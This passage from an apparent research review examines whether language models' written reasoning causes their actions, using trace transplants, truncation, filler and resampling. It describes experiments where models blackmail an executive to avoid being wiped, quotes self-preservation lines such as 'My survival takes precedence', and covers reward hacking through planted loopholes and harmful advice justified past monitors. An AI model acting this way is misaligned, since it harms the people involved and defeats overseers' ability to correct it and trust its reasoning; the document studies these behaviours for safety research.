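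The results were different on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge. Of the first correct answers under the forced version, 64.4 percent came before the trace stated the answer, presumably because the receiving models often knew it already. Howe and Carroll's choice tasks, which don't require written reasoning, are more like these questions than like competition mathematics, so a match between trace and action is weaker evidence that the trace was needed.

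The forced and free versions also measure different things in a biased model. Forcing an immediate action isolates the action step. If the actor may continue the trace, it can add its own excuse, so the result includes part of its trace-writing bias. When the trace is cut before its conclusion, the forced version separates the two biases better, but the actor has to choose an action at a point where it would normally have continued the trace.

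### Text the model would not have written

The main threat to every transplant is that the receiving model may treat the trace as something it would never have produced. A model can ignore or correct a planted step, as Kang and colleagues' altered additions showed, and a foreign trace can also confuse it.

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if it couldn't. They compared the two kinds in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this by raising doubts, ethical concerns or other options. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had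 the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

The three kinds of off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. The pattern was the same in a second scenario, in which the model might expose somebody's private conduct, and when sentences were inserted at random positions.

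The text just after the insertion partly explains the difference. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24 to 28 percent of the off-policy sentences but 11 percent of the on-policy ones. It changed its plan almost equally often after both kinds (62 to 65 percent for off-policy sentences, 67 percent for on-policy ones). The new plan was not always better. For example, after a handwritten question about whether this was the right approach, one model turned from the executive's passcode to the idea of exposing his affair.

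The comparison doesn't isolate naturalness perfectly. The researchers matched sentences by similarity of meaning, but a sentence that the model writes for the occasion may still be more specific than a stock expression of doubt, and some of its advantage could come from that extra detail. Even so, the result is reason for serious caution about the two-by-two design, because a null result with foreign text would have led to the wrong conclusion about the effect of native text.

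EleutherAI measured naturalness by the probability that the receiving model assigned to the pasted words. For 100-word openings from the donor, this averaged about 23 percent per word (as a geometric mean), and the exploit rate was 18.6 percent. For openings from a differently trained model family, the probability was 7 percent and the exploit rate 3.8 percent. For openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request, they were 4 percent and 0.9 percent. Naturalness doesn't fully explain the exploit rates, because Claude's five-word openings were more probable than those from the other model family but led to far fewer exploits (0.5 percent against 3.8).

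The original and trained models in the two-by-two design are closely related, which should help, but they may still differ in how sensitive they are to text from another model. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about the next word while reading different texts. Each of five chat models was more certain when reading its own responses than when reading any other model's. The difference was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. In one model family, it appeared only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and reinforcement learning widened it. Greater uncertainty could by itself raise a low violation rate or lower a high one, and the trained model may be more prone to it than the original.

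Models can also resist a reasoning trace without recognising that somebody else wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models simple preference questions, such as whether they prefer independent or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently. They then planted reasoning in favour of the other option and had the model continue. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected the planted conclusion 48.6 percent of the time. When asked afterwards whether someone had inserted text, it identified the insertion in about 35 percent of cases, with no false alarms. In a quarter of all cases, it resisted the planted reasoning but mistook it for its own.

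The two-by-two design is meant to measure some of this resistance. A model that prefers independent games and returns to them after reading the case for blockbusters has a leaning that the text doesn't override. Resistance is an artefact only when the model resists because the text is foreign. Wang and colleagues separated the two by also planting foreign reasoning that agreed with the model's preference. Depending on the model, the odds of resistance were between 6.5 and 32.4 times higher when the planted reasoning opposed the preference. In a separate comparison, they found that a mismatch in style mostly affected whether a model noticed the insertion, while a mismatch in preference mostly affected whether it resisted.

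If foreign text affects both models less than their own text does, the original model stays closer to 10 percent with the trained model's trace, and the trained model stays closer to 80 percent with the original's. The estimated text effect is then too small and the estimated action-step effect too large. If foreign text instead makes both models more likely to misbehave, as the traces from other questions did in the forum study, the estimates of both effects are too large and the estimated interaction is too low.

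### Controls

In the two cells where a model acts on its own trace, the trace must be pasted in, as it is in the other two. If the trained model breaks the rule 80 percent of the time in normal use but 70 percent after getting its own trace back, the procedure accounts for the 10-point drop. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) illustrates the comparison with an experiment that placed reasoning from one decision after the prompt of another, where the agent had chosen differently. With 90 percent of the trace in place, the agent's preferred action matched the reasoning in 68.9 percent of 396 mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5 percent of 396 matched pairs.

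In the same experiment's mismatched pairs, the agent gave on average 67 percent of its probability to the action from the trace and between 13 and 17 percent to the action from the prompt. The remaining 16 to 20 percent went to actions that neither the trace nor the prompt had led to, which is a sign of disruption. An experiment with only two options can't show this, so it would help to count unclear and refused recommendations separately.

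A measure of general performance is even less informative. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a navigation model's score fell from 72 to 12 percent when experimenters gave it a fixed trace that didn't fit its surroundings, and to 17 percent when they kept the model's own trace but randomly reversed its direction words. They concluded that the model follows what the reasoning concludes. The second test supports this better than the first, but a confused model would also score badly. Counting how often the model went in the reversed direction would help distinguish following the reasoning from being confused by it.

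Traces from unrelated questions show how much of an effect comes from having any foreign trace. Shuffled text is a further control that keeps the vocabulary but destroys the argument. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) used this control with diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes and not strictly from left to right. Three such models followed a coherent rationale for the opposite answer 27.7 points more often than a shuffled one. However, shuffled text is very unnatural, so it may disrupt a model in ways that a readable trace would not.

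To control for style, a third model can paraphrase all the traces in the same manner, so that both actors receive text that is about equally unlike their own. If the text effect remains, it probably comes from the content and not from phrases that only the trained model uses. However, every cell then contains off-policy text. The paraphrasing model may also repair a bad argument without anyone noticing, so someone has to check that the excuses are still there.

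Differences in trace length can confound the comparison because reinforcement learning often changes how much a model writes. In EleutherAI's experiment, 100 words of the donor's text caused over four times as many exploits as five words did. A longer trace can contain more arguments, and it puts more text between the constitution and the action. Experimenters can compare traces of similar length or cut them all to the same number of words, as long as the cuts fall at comparable points in the argument.

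The most important control is to cut the trace before it states a conclusion, so that the model receiving it sees only the argument. With Howe and Carroll's main instructions, the experimenter would also have to remove the opening statement of preference. A classifier or another model can then check whether the remaining text still reveals the answer.

The experimenter can also keep the traces on-policy by selecting them from the actor's own writing. With the invented rates above, the original model breaks the rule in one in ten responses, so a few thousand samples should include some traces that misread the constitution much as the trained model does. The trained model will also occasionally write a fair trace. The experimenter should choose these traces for their arguments and not for the actions they led to, because a trace selected for its outcome will tend to reproduce that outcome regardless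 of its arguments.

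## Removing, cutting short and resampling the reasoning

A transplant replaces one argument with another, so the model still has an argument in its context when it acts. An experimenter can also remove the argument. If a model trained to recommend the quick payoff still recommends it without writing any reasoning, it didn't need a written justification to make that choice. There are four main ways to do this kind of ablation, and each tests something different.

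| Ablation | What the model has in front of it when it acts | What a change in the action suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | The prompt and an empty reasoning section | The model needed some written reasoning to reach the action |
| Trace cut short, answer forced | The prompt and the first part of its own trace | The missing part mattered |
| Filler | The prompt and a row of dots or irrelevant text | The content mattered, and not just the extra computation that more tokens allow |
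| One idea removed, rest regenerated | The prompt, the trace up to that idea, and a new continuation | The idea mattered, even though the model had a chance to replace it |

Removing one idea tests the trace-writing step and the action step together, because the model writes again afterwards and can make up for the removal. The other ablations hold the text fixed, so they test only the action step.

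### Cut traces and rows of dots

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the cutting and filler tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. They cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, asked for an immediate answer each time, and counted how often it matched the answer after the full trace.

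The trace changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions, which the model could mostly answer without reasoning. How much the model relied on the trace had little to do with whether the trace improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about 1 point, yet the model relied on its traces more there than on any other set except the algebra problems. So a trace can change answers without improving them, and comparing accuracy with and without reasoning would not reveal this.

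Another test put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and had the model write the rest. One problem said that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four. When the 24 was changed to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. On all eight sets, this test showed more reliance on the trace than cutting it short did. Part of the difference may come from resampling, since a new continuation can reach a different answer even without a planted mistake.

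Replacing the trace with dots didn't improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the extra computation alone didn't explain why reasoning helped. Zaman and Srivastava now use a single ellipsis for this test, because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. They count a trace as faithful if removing it changes the answer. This measures whether the answer depends on the trace, which is not the standard meaning of faithfulness.

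### Scoring how much the trace was needed

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned the no-trace test into a score. Write $p$ for the probability of the model's answer after its own trace, and $p_\varnothing$ for the probability of the same answer when an instruction tells the model not to think. The score is

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{\log p-\log p_\varnothing}{-(\log p+\log p_\varnothing)}.$$

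The score is zero if the trace makes no difference and approaches 1 if the answer is very unlikely without the trace. A companion score, Substantivity, replaces $p_\varnothing$ with the answer's probability after an irrelevant trace of the same length, such as a date calculation placed before a question about binary strings.

The Necessity score is hard to interpret when a model is confident. The score is 0.83 if removing the trace lowers the probability of an action from 99 to 90 percent, but only 0.52 if the probability falls from 60 to 20 percent. The trace looks more necessary in the first case, even though the model would still take the action 90 percent of the time without it. Models are often nearly certain of their action after reinforcement learning, so an experimenter studying a trained bias should report both probabilities along with the score.

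To check their scores, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on prompts that already revealed the answer, so that it would reason after the fact. They argue that reasoning written under such a prompt can't contribute causally to the answer. That claim is too strong, because the model may still copy the answer from the trace even when the prompt makes the trace unnecessary. The loan model needed only the applicant's nationality, which was in its prompt, to give the rewarded recommendation, but it still followed a trace that contradicted that recommendation most of the time.

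### Which models change their answer after reasoning

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer a model was forced to give before any reasoning with its answer afterwards. The questions covered common sense, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's reasoning traces, changed their answer in 65 percent of cases. Instruction-tuned models changed theirs in 25 percent, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning in 24 percent. The reasoning-trained models, however, more often changed to the right answer.

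The researchers also forced an answer after each reasoning step and tracked the probability of the final answer. This probability usually stayed flat for instruction-tuned models but rose for distilled models, often sharply at the last step. Results for the reasoning-trained models were mixed. In one of them, QwQ-32B, the probability shifted clearly even when the final answer was the same as the initial one.

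A model that guesses randomly among four options before reasoning, and then works out an answer, would change its answer 75 percent of the time. The distilled models began with much more uncertainty than the others, so the 65 percent rate at which they changed answers may partly reflect a weakness at answering without reasoning. A model with a trained bias towards one simple option wouldn't necessarily have that weakness.

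A model with a low rate of change may still follow its trace, because the trace may agree with the first answer. Fu and colleagues altered the instruction and the reasoning separately and found that reasoning-trained models depended on their text more cleanly than distilled ones did. Both results can be right if a reasoning-trained model rarely needs its trace but follows whatever trace it has. Macar and colleagues measured the gradual pull of hinted traces on a distilled model, so other types may show less of it.

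Lewis-Lim and colleagues also looked at cases where a planted hint had changed the answer. In some distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer rose over the course of the trace, even when the trace contained no acknowledgement of the hint. In reasoning-trained models, it was usually high from the start, including when the hint was credited in the trace. A trace can therefore include the true cause of an answer and still have little effect on that answer.

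### Breaking rules with and without reasoning

The obvious experiment for a model that breaks rules is to count its violations with reasoning switched on and then off. The results are hard to interpret because reasoning can also make models without any special training behave better or worse.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means the user loses a raise. When the models had to choose immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80 percent of the time. Reasoning made honesty more likely across several model families, and longer reasoning generally helped more. By contrast, *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that four Qwen3 models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when thinking was switched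 on, often because the reasoning concentrated on producing what the user wanted. Instructing the models to look for simple confirmation, without re-examining the logic, made them even more likely to comply.

A comparison within the trained model alone is therefore misleading. Suppose it breaks its constitution in 80 percent of cases with reasoning and 60 percent without. The reasoning seems to be responsible for 20 points. But suppose also that the original model, before training, breaks the constitution in 10 percent of cases with reasoning and 25 percent without, because it needs to think to apply the principles properly. Training then added 70 points with reasoning and only 35 without. Half of the trained bias depends on the reasoning, considerably more than the first comparison suggested. (These numbers are invented.)

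Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, show how much an agent may need its reasoning to obey a rule. Their agent had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. It received occasional announcements that a file's lock status had changed, without the new status, so it had to work out from the history whether the file was locked. Without reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock, compared with 1.4 to 2.3 percent with reasoning. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2 percent without reasoning and 3.4 to 4.8 percent with it.

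The content of the reasoning mattered here. On 400 saved situations, Qwen3-8B violated a lock in 49 percent of its attempts without reasoning, 47 percent when dots of equal length replaced the reasoning, and 6 percent after its own reasoning. An accurate table of which files were locked lowered the rate only to 32 percent, and the model often moved a file that the table listed as locked. Its own reasoning apparently both established the facts and connected them to what the rule allowed.

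Switching off an agent's current reasoning may leave its earlier reasoning in the prompt, where it can still affect decisions. When Mouseli and Moayedi switched off only the current reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B made 9.75 violations per 100 decisions if they had deleted its earlier reasoning and replies, but 1.25 if they had kept them, partly because it attempted fewer moves. Old text can also do harm. When a note correctly said that a file was unlocked but a later event locked it, Qwen3-8B without current reasoning moved the file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and 10 of 75 without them. An excuse in earlier reasoning might similarly bias later decisions, so an experimenter who wants to remove the excuse has to delete it from the whole history.

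### Ablations that disturb more than the argument

Switching off reasoning usually means changing the instructions, which can itself affect the choice. Yuan and colleagues found that asking a model to reason could make it favour honesty before it had written anything. A cleaner test keeps the request to reason but makes the model answer immediately.

They also found that rewording the dilemma, sampling a new trace and adding random noise to the model's activations each reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. If the same is true of rule-breaking in general, deleting a trace might reduce violations by disturbing the model, regardless of what the trace argued. An experimenter can check this by applying a disturbance that leaves the argument intact, such as paraphrasing the trace, and measuring how much of the reduction it reproduces.

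The same paper argues that the content of reasoning can't fully explain reasoning's effect on honesty, partly because the content often doesn't reveal the decision. The researchers cut off Gemma 3 27B's reasoning traces just before the model stated a choice and had another model predict that choice. The predictor was right for about 97 percent of the traces that ended honestly but only about 53 percent of those that ended in deception, which the researchers describe as no better than chance. But the sample was split evenly between the two kinds. If these figures are the shares of each kind that the predictor identified, it called only 3 percent of honest traces deceptive, so its predictions of deception were right about 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Roughly half of the deceptive traces revealed the decision, and the rest read like balanced surveys of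 the options. For those, something other than the visible argument may have determined the choice, though a balanced survey could also have influenced the model in ways the predictor missed.

### How early the reward becomes available

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use cut traces to detect reward hacking. They reason that a model usually hacks when the loophole is easier than the task, so it should be able to earn the reward before it has done much of the work. Their method, TRACE, takes a finished response, keeps the first part of its reasoning, closes the reasoning section and makes the model answer. For mathematics, it samples five answers and records the share that earn the reward. Repeating this at later and later cuts gives a curve, and the score is the area under it:

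$$\text{TRACE}=\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(a)\mid x,\,r_{\le t}\big]\,dt,$$

where $r_{\le t}$ is the first fraction $t$ of the trace and $\hat R$ is the reward that training actually used, loophole included. If the expected reward jumps from 0 to 1 at fraction $u$, the area is $1-u$. A model that could cheat after a tenth of its trace scores 0.9, and one that has to work through nine tenths of the problem scores 0.1.

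The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on problems with deliberate loopholes. Some mathematics prompts contained the right answer disguised as a problem number. In another version, the checker accepted any negative number. The programming versions either put a solution in the prompt or accepted any program containing the word "else". To identify hacks, they closed the loophole or replaced the hint with a wrong one, then checked whether the response still succeeded. TRACE flagged a response if its score exceeded the model's average before reinforcement learning.

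The baseline was a larger model that read the traces and looked for signs of cheating. On mathematics with the disguised answer, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. F1 penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. TRACE still exceeded 0.8 when only about a quarter of the mathematics training problems contained the hint. By contrast, trace length and divergence from the starting model changed in much the same way whether or not a model was hacking.

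The negative-number loophole produced a clear bias in the action step. In one response, the model calculated 115,200 ways to arrange some books, then gave −115,200 as its answer. The mathematics in its reasoning gave no reason for the minus sign. Answers forced by cutting the reasoning short early on were also negative, so the model added the sign whether or not it had finished the calculation. In one programming run, the smallest model stopped writing any reasoning, so there was nothing for TRACE to cut.

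The disguised answer is harder to classify. In one example, answers forced early in the trace already matched the hint, while the full trace first reached a different, incorrect result and only switched to the hinted number at the end. An early rise shows that the opening of the trace was enough to get the reward, but not that the model had settled on the hack, because forcing an answer may prompt it to fall back on a hint it would otherwise have examined further. The area also mixes timing with probability. A model that earns the reward half the time at every cut gets the same score, 0.5, as one that goes from never earning it to always earning it at the midpoint.

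Howe and Carroll's choices would be a poor fit for TRACE as it stands. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn that a model that can solve a task in a single pass will use a long trace to justify its answer, not to compute it. Even an unbiased model could recommend the delayed payoff at the first cut. Because the main instructions were to give a preference first, the biased model's curve might jump within a sentence or two, when it stated its preference. It would be more informative to compare the biased model's forced answer before that sentence with the original model's, perhaps in combination with a probe of the model's internal state.

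### When the action survives without the trace

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is cut or has errors added, it can reach that answer without the original reasoning. It may still have used the reasoning when the text was intact. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that answers often survived such changes in the early ablations, and concludes that they didn't depend on the written steps. Many discussions of reasoning traces make the same invalid inference.

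Mouseli and Moayedi's data separate the two claims. They tested 114 pairs of situations that differed only in whether one log file had started out locked or unlocked. When the file was locked, Qwen3-8B never moved it after reasoning about that version, and moved it in only 4 cases without reasoning. Judging by the ablation, the reasoning hardly mattered for this decision. But when the model received the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 cases, nearly as many as the 45 in which it moved the unlocked file after the same reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern in 104 pairs. It moved the locked file in 0 cases after reasoning about that version, 9 without reasoning, and 41 after receiving the reasoning for the unlocked version. Both models could usually leave the locked file alone without reasoning, but the reasoning they were given could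 still change what they did.

The swap doesn't prove that the original trace kept the model from moving the file, since the prompt also pointed that way. It does show that the text affects the action. If a model with a trained bias still takes the biased action when its trace is deleted, but not when the trace is replaced with a fair one, then the bias can affect the action directly, but a written argument can still override it.

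In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that is part of the model's computation from reasoning that only rationalizes. They draw on Lanham and colleagues and on Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that models rely on their traces more when a task is hard. To find examples where the reasoning is part of the computation, they plant errors in the trace and keep the examples where performance drops. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model uses only its trace in those examples. They treat the reasoning in the discarded examples as decorative, but the filter is less reliable there, because a planted error may fail to change a model's answer even when a whole trace arguing the other way would change it.

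Whether a task needs written reasoning depends partly on the model's architecture. As a transformer (the standard design for language models) computes one token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. The model can feed a high-level result back into its lower layers only by writing it down and reading it again. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between readable steps. For Gemma 3 27B, they calculate an upper bound of

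$$11322+20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. At the maximum length, this is 11,662 operations. Doubling the text adds only 20, which helps explain why a row of dots is a poor substitute for reasoning. The dots allow more calculation side by side but hardly lengthen the chain. A calculation that needs a longer chain has to go through the written trace. (As an upper bound, the figure says little about how much of this depth a model actually uses.)

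*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure and finds that it has grown slowly across open models in recent years. By construction, reinforcement learning can't change this measure, but it can teach the model a shorter route to the same action. The choices in Howe and Carroll's study and many exploits need no written steps. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues turned their hint into a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12, the models took longer to learn the hack, and their traces revealed it more often.

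The choice in Howe and Carroll's experiment needs no calculation, but the trace may still have influenced it. In the hint experiments, the model could also have named an option at once, yet the nudged traces changed its answer. Whether a task needs written reasoning depends on the task and the model's capacity, so it does not show whether the model used its reasoning on a particular occasion. Finding that out requires changing the reasoning text.

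### Removing one idea from the blackmail traces

A whole trace may influence the action even if some of its arguments have no effect. Macar and colleagues tested individual ideas in their blackmail scenario, in which an executive plans to wipe an AI email assistant. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four large reasoning models, then had the model write 100 new continuations from every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence in the traces by its function, such as assessing the situation, spotting leverage, planning or self-preservation.

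The simplest measure compares outcomes when sentence $S_i$ is present with outcomes when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place. By this measure, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. But the measure is flawed because the model often restates the missing idea a few sentences later.

They therefore counted how hard it was to get rid of an idea. After removing a sentence, they generated a new continuation and looked for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match was close enough, they resampled from there, and so on until the idea stayed away. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned:

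$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A\mid S_i)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the outcome with the sentence in place, $A'$ is the outcome after resampling, and $T_j\not\approx S_i$ means that the new sentence at position $j$ differs in meaning from the original.

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome that happens around half the time, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points. With 100 continuations on each side, chance alone would produce a divergence of around 0.01, so such small values presumably come from pooling many sentences and amount to no detectable effect. Sentences that planned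 the blackmail, for example by proposing an email to the executive about his affair, were harder to remove and more important.

A stated motive can have no effect on a model's action even when its plan does. To write a blackmail email, the model has to decide whom to threaten, what to threaten them with, and what to demand. It makes those decisions in the plan and carries them out in the email. "My primary goal is survival" adds almost nothing, because the prompt already makes clear that the system faces deletion within minutes and that one man can stop the deletion. The model can go from those facts to the leverage and the plan without stating a motive.

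The measure probably exaggerates this contrast, because it selects continuations by their later content and so doesn't remove an idea while holding everything else equal. If a continuation never returns to the plan of threatening the executive, the model has very likely chosen another course, and blackmail would then be rare even if the planning sentence had no influence of its own. The result for self-preservation is less open to this objection, because Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation statements into traces and found almost no effect on the blackmail rate, even when the model itself had produced the statements at that point.

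They call the result a null finding and don't claim that the models lack a drive for self-preservation. Such a drive could produce the plan inside the model whether or not the trace mentions survival. The experiment tests only the effect of the sentence in the trace, which could describe a real motive without itself influencing the plan. They still regard the result as some evidence against the motive, because a model that turns its attention to survival and is no more likely to blackmail anyone doesn't seem to be acting on that motive.

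The same procedure would suit the model that wrote it might not need the larger reward in a year. An experimenter could remove that remark, resample until nothing similar appeared, and count how often the model still recommended the immediate payoff. The model's opening statement of preference is more like the blackmail plan, because it already contains the action.

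## Training on the reasoning alone or on the action alone

Resampling a blackmail trace changes one response but not the model. Experimenters can also change the model itself, by training it on only the reasoning or only the action and checking whether the other changes. If a model trained only on excuses for the quick payoff starts recommending it, then training on the excuses was enough to bias the action. A model trained only to recommend the quick payoff might also start writing excuses for it, which would show that the excuses can appear without being taught directly.

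### Masking the loss

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. Training reduces a loss, which is high when the model gives the example's tokens a low probability. A mask $m_t$, set to 1 or 0 for each token, decides which tokens count:

$$L=-\sum_{t} m_t\,\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The loss is $-\log\pi(r\mid x)$ if only the trace tokens count and $-\log\pi(a\mid x,r)$ if only the action tokens count. The mask therefore determines whether training targets the trace-writing step or the action step.

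Reinforcement learning can be restricted in the same way. *Allspark* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher model and a student model each write part of a response. The final answer determines the reward, but the loss includes only the teacher's reasoning tokens. The teacher can therefore learn any reasoning that leads to a rewarded answer, whereas a model in supervised training learns to copy the reasoning it is given.

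Training on the reasoning or the action alone can still change the other, because the same weights compute both. Masking a trace token removes that token's own term from the loss, but the answer tokens still draw on the model's internal state at the masked position. As *EKLAV* (2026) points out, training on answers alone can therefore change how the model processes its reasoning. Training on traces alone can also change the answers. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) trained three models to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. On all three question sets, accuracy was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher when the loss covered only the justification than when it covered both parts. The models answered before writing the justification, so training on the justification must have affected the answers through the shared weights.

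Anyone training on actions alone also has to decide what to put in place of the trace. One option is to keep a trace in the context but mask it from the loss. But if the trace already argues for the quick payoff, the model will probably recommend it anyway, and the example teaches the model little. For an action of one token, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $1-\pi(a\mid x,r)$, so an action with a probability of 95 percent gets one eighteenth of the gradient it would get at 10 percent.

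The other option is to leave the reasoning section empty. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) explains that if the empty section counts towards the loss, the model learns to write no reasoning. Masking the section avoids rewarding empty reasoning while still training the model on the answer. Researchers trying to locate a bias need this mask because they can't see what a model's reasoning would do once it has stopped reasoning.

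### Four copies of one model

A test could use four copies of the original model from Howe and Carroll's experiment and a set of responses that misread the constitution and then recommend the quick payoff. One copy is trained on only the reasoning traces, a second on only the recommendations, and a third on both. The fourth is trained on neither and serves as the control.

A model trained on harmless examples of the same length and format is a better control than the untrained model alone, because fine-tuning on harmless text can also change behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice, and the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points.

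Each copy then takes the same test twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. A copy's learned bias is how much more it breaks the rules than the control does in the same mode.

| Where the learned bias appears | Copy trained on traces only | Copy trained on actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Only with reasoning on | The bias is in the traces and reaches the action through them | Training on actions also biased the reasoning, and the action depends on it |
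| Only with reasoning off | The action step changed, but reasoning overrides the change | The action step is biased, but reasoning overrides it |
| In both modes | Training on traces also biased the action step | The action step overrides fair reasoning, or the reasoning is biased too |
| In neither mode | The model doesn't follow the excuses, or never learned to write them | The model didn't learn the action |

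Reading the traces helps with the ambiguous cells, and transplanting a fair trace helps more.

The copy trained on both the reasoning and the action shows whether their effects add up. If it breaks the rule much more often than the other two results would predict, the bias may require both a tendency to choose the rule-breaking action and reasoning that excuses it. But the comparison depends on how the loss weights the two parts. With a 300-token trace and a 10-token recommendation, only about 3 percent of the trained tokens belong to the action, so the copy may learn the excuses much better than the action. Giving each part the same total weight would make the comparison fairer.

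The experiments below each cover part of this comparison.

### Excuses that appear without training on traces

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model to act badly without a reasoning trace, then let it write out its reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with KTO, as Howe and Carroll later did, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users approved when the model encouraged them to take drugs, steal or be violent. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement.

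For the reasoning test, the researchers took a version of the model trained with 10 percent such users and asked it to think in a hidden scratchpad. They described the same person once as easily convinced and once as independent, and compared the traces. Thinking almost never led the model to drop the harmful encouragement. The model almost always justified the encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the case, even when the researchers had written the case to make that as difficult as possible. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on this work, quotes a trace in which the model plans "language that makes it sound like a necessary evil" and leaves out the negative consequences.

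Williams and colleagues called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". It shows that a model can write excuses in its trace without any training on traces. But the trained actions were whole messages to users, and a message that encourages somebody to keep taking a drug usually contains reasons, so training would have reinforced those reasons too. The researchers suspect that the model internalized the justifications it gave to users and reused them in its scratchpad. Training on a bare choice between two options would separate the action from the reasons for it more cleanly. The researchers also analyzed the traces qualitatively, so they don't report how often the excuses appeared.

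Chua and colleagues found similar behaviour after supervised training, in *Thought Crime* (2025). As Kaplan recounts, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful medical advice with its reasoning switched off, then switched the reasoning on for testing. The model still gave misaligned answers, often after a harmless-sounding justification that a monitor didn't flag. The effects were much weaker in an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers didn't test the trained model with reasoning off, so their results don't show whether reasoning made the bias stronger or weaker.

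### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan ran that comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers but no reasoning, and the share of harmful answers ranged from none to all. The main test was unrelated to medicine and used 180 prompts, based on 30 questions, to measure whether the model would decline resources, access or influence that its task didn't require. A separate test used new medical questions.

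For each model, the table shows how many percentage points less often it declined than the model trained only on correct advice, and how often it gave harmful medical advice.

| Harmful share of training | Drop in declining, reasoning on | Drop in declining, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0% | 25% |
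| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7% | 54% |

At 75 percent, the training had clearly biased the model's immediate answers, but reasoning removed nearly all of the bias. We would expect the opposite if the model had to produce a justification before misbehaving. At 100 percent, the bias appeared both with and without reasoning, which agrees with Chua and colleagues' result.

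Part of the difference between the modes comes from the percentage scale. With reasoning on, the model trained on correct advice declined 96.6 percent of the time, and a moderate bias would lower a rate that high only slightly. Comparing odds reduces this problem. Training on 75 percent harmful advice divided the odds of declining by about 5.3 with reasoning off and 1.4 with reasoning on. Training on 100 percent harmful advice divided them by 8.9 and 5.2. By this measure, reasoning still hid most of the bias at 75 percent, but considerably less of it at 100 percent.

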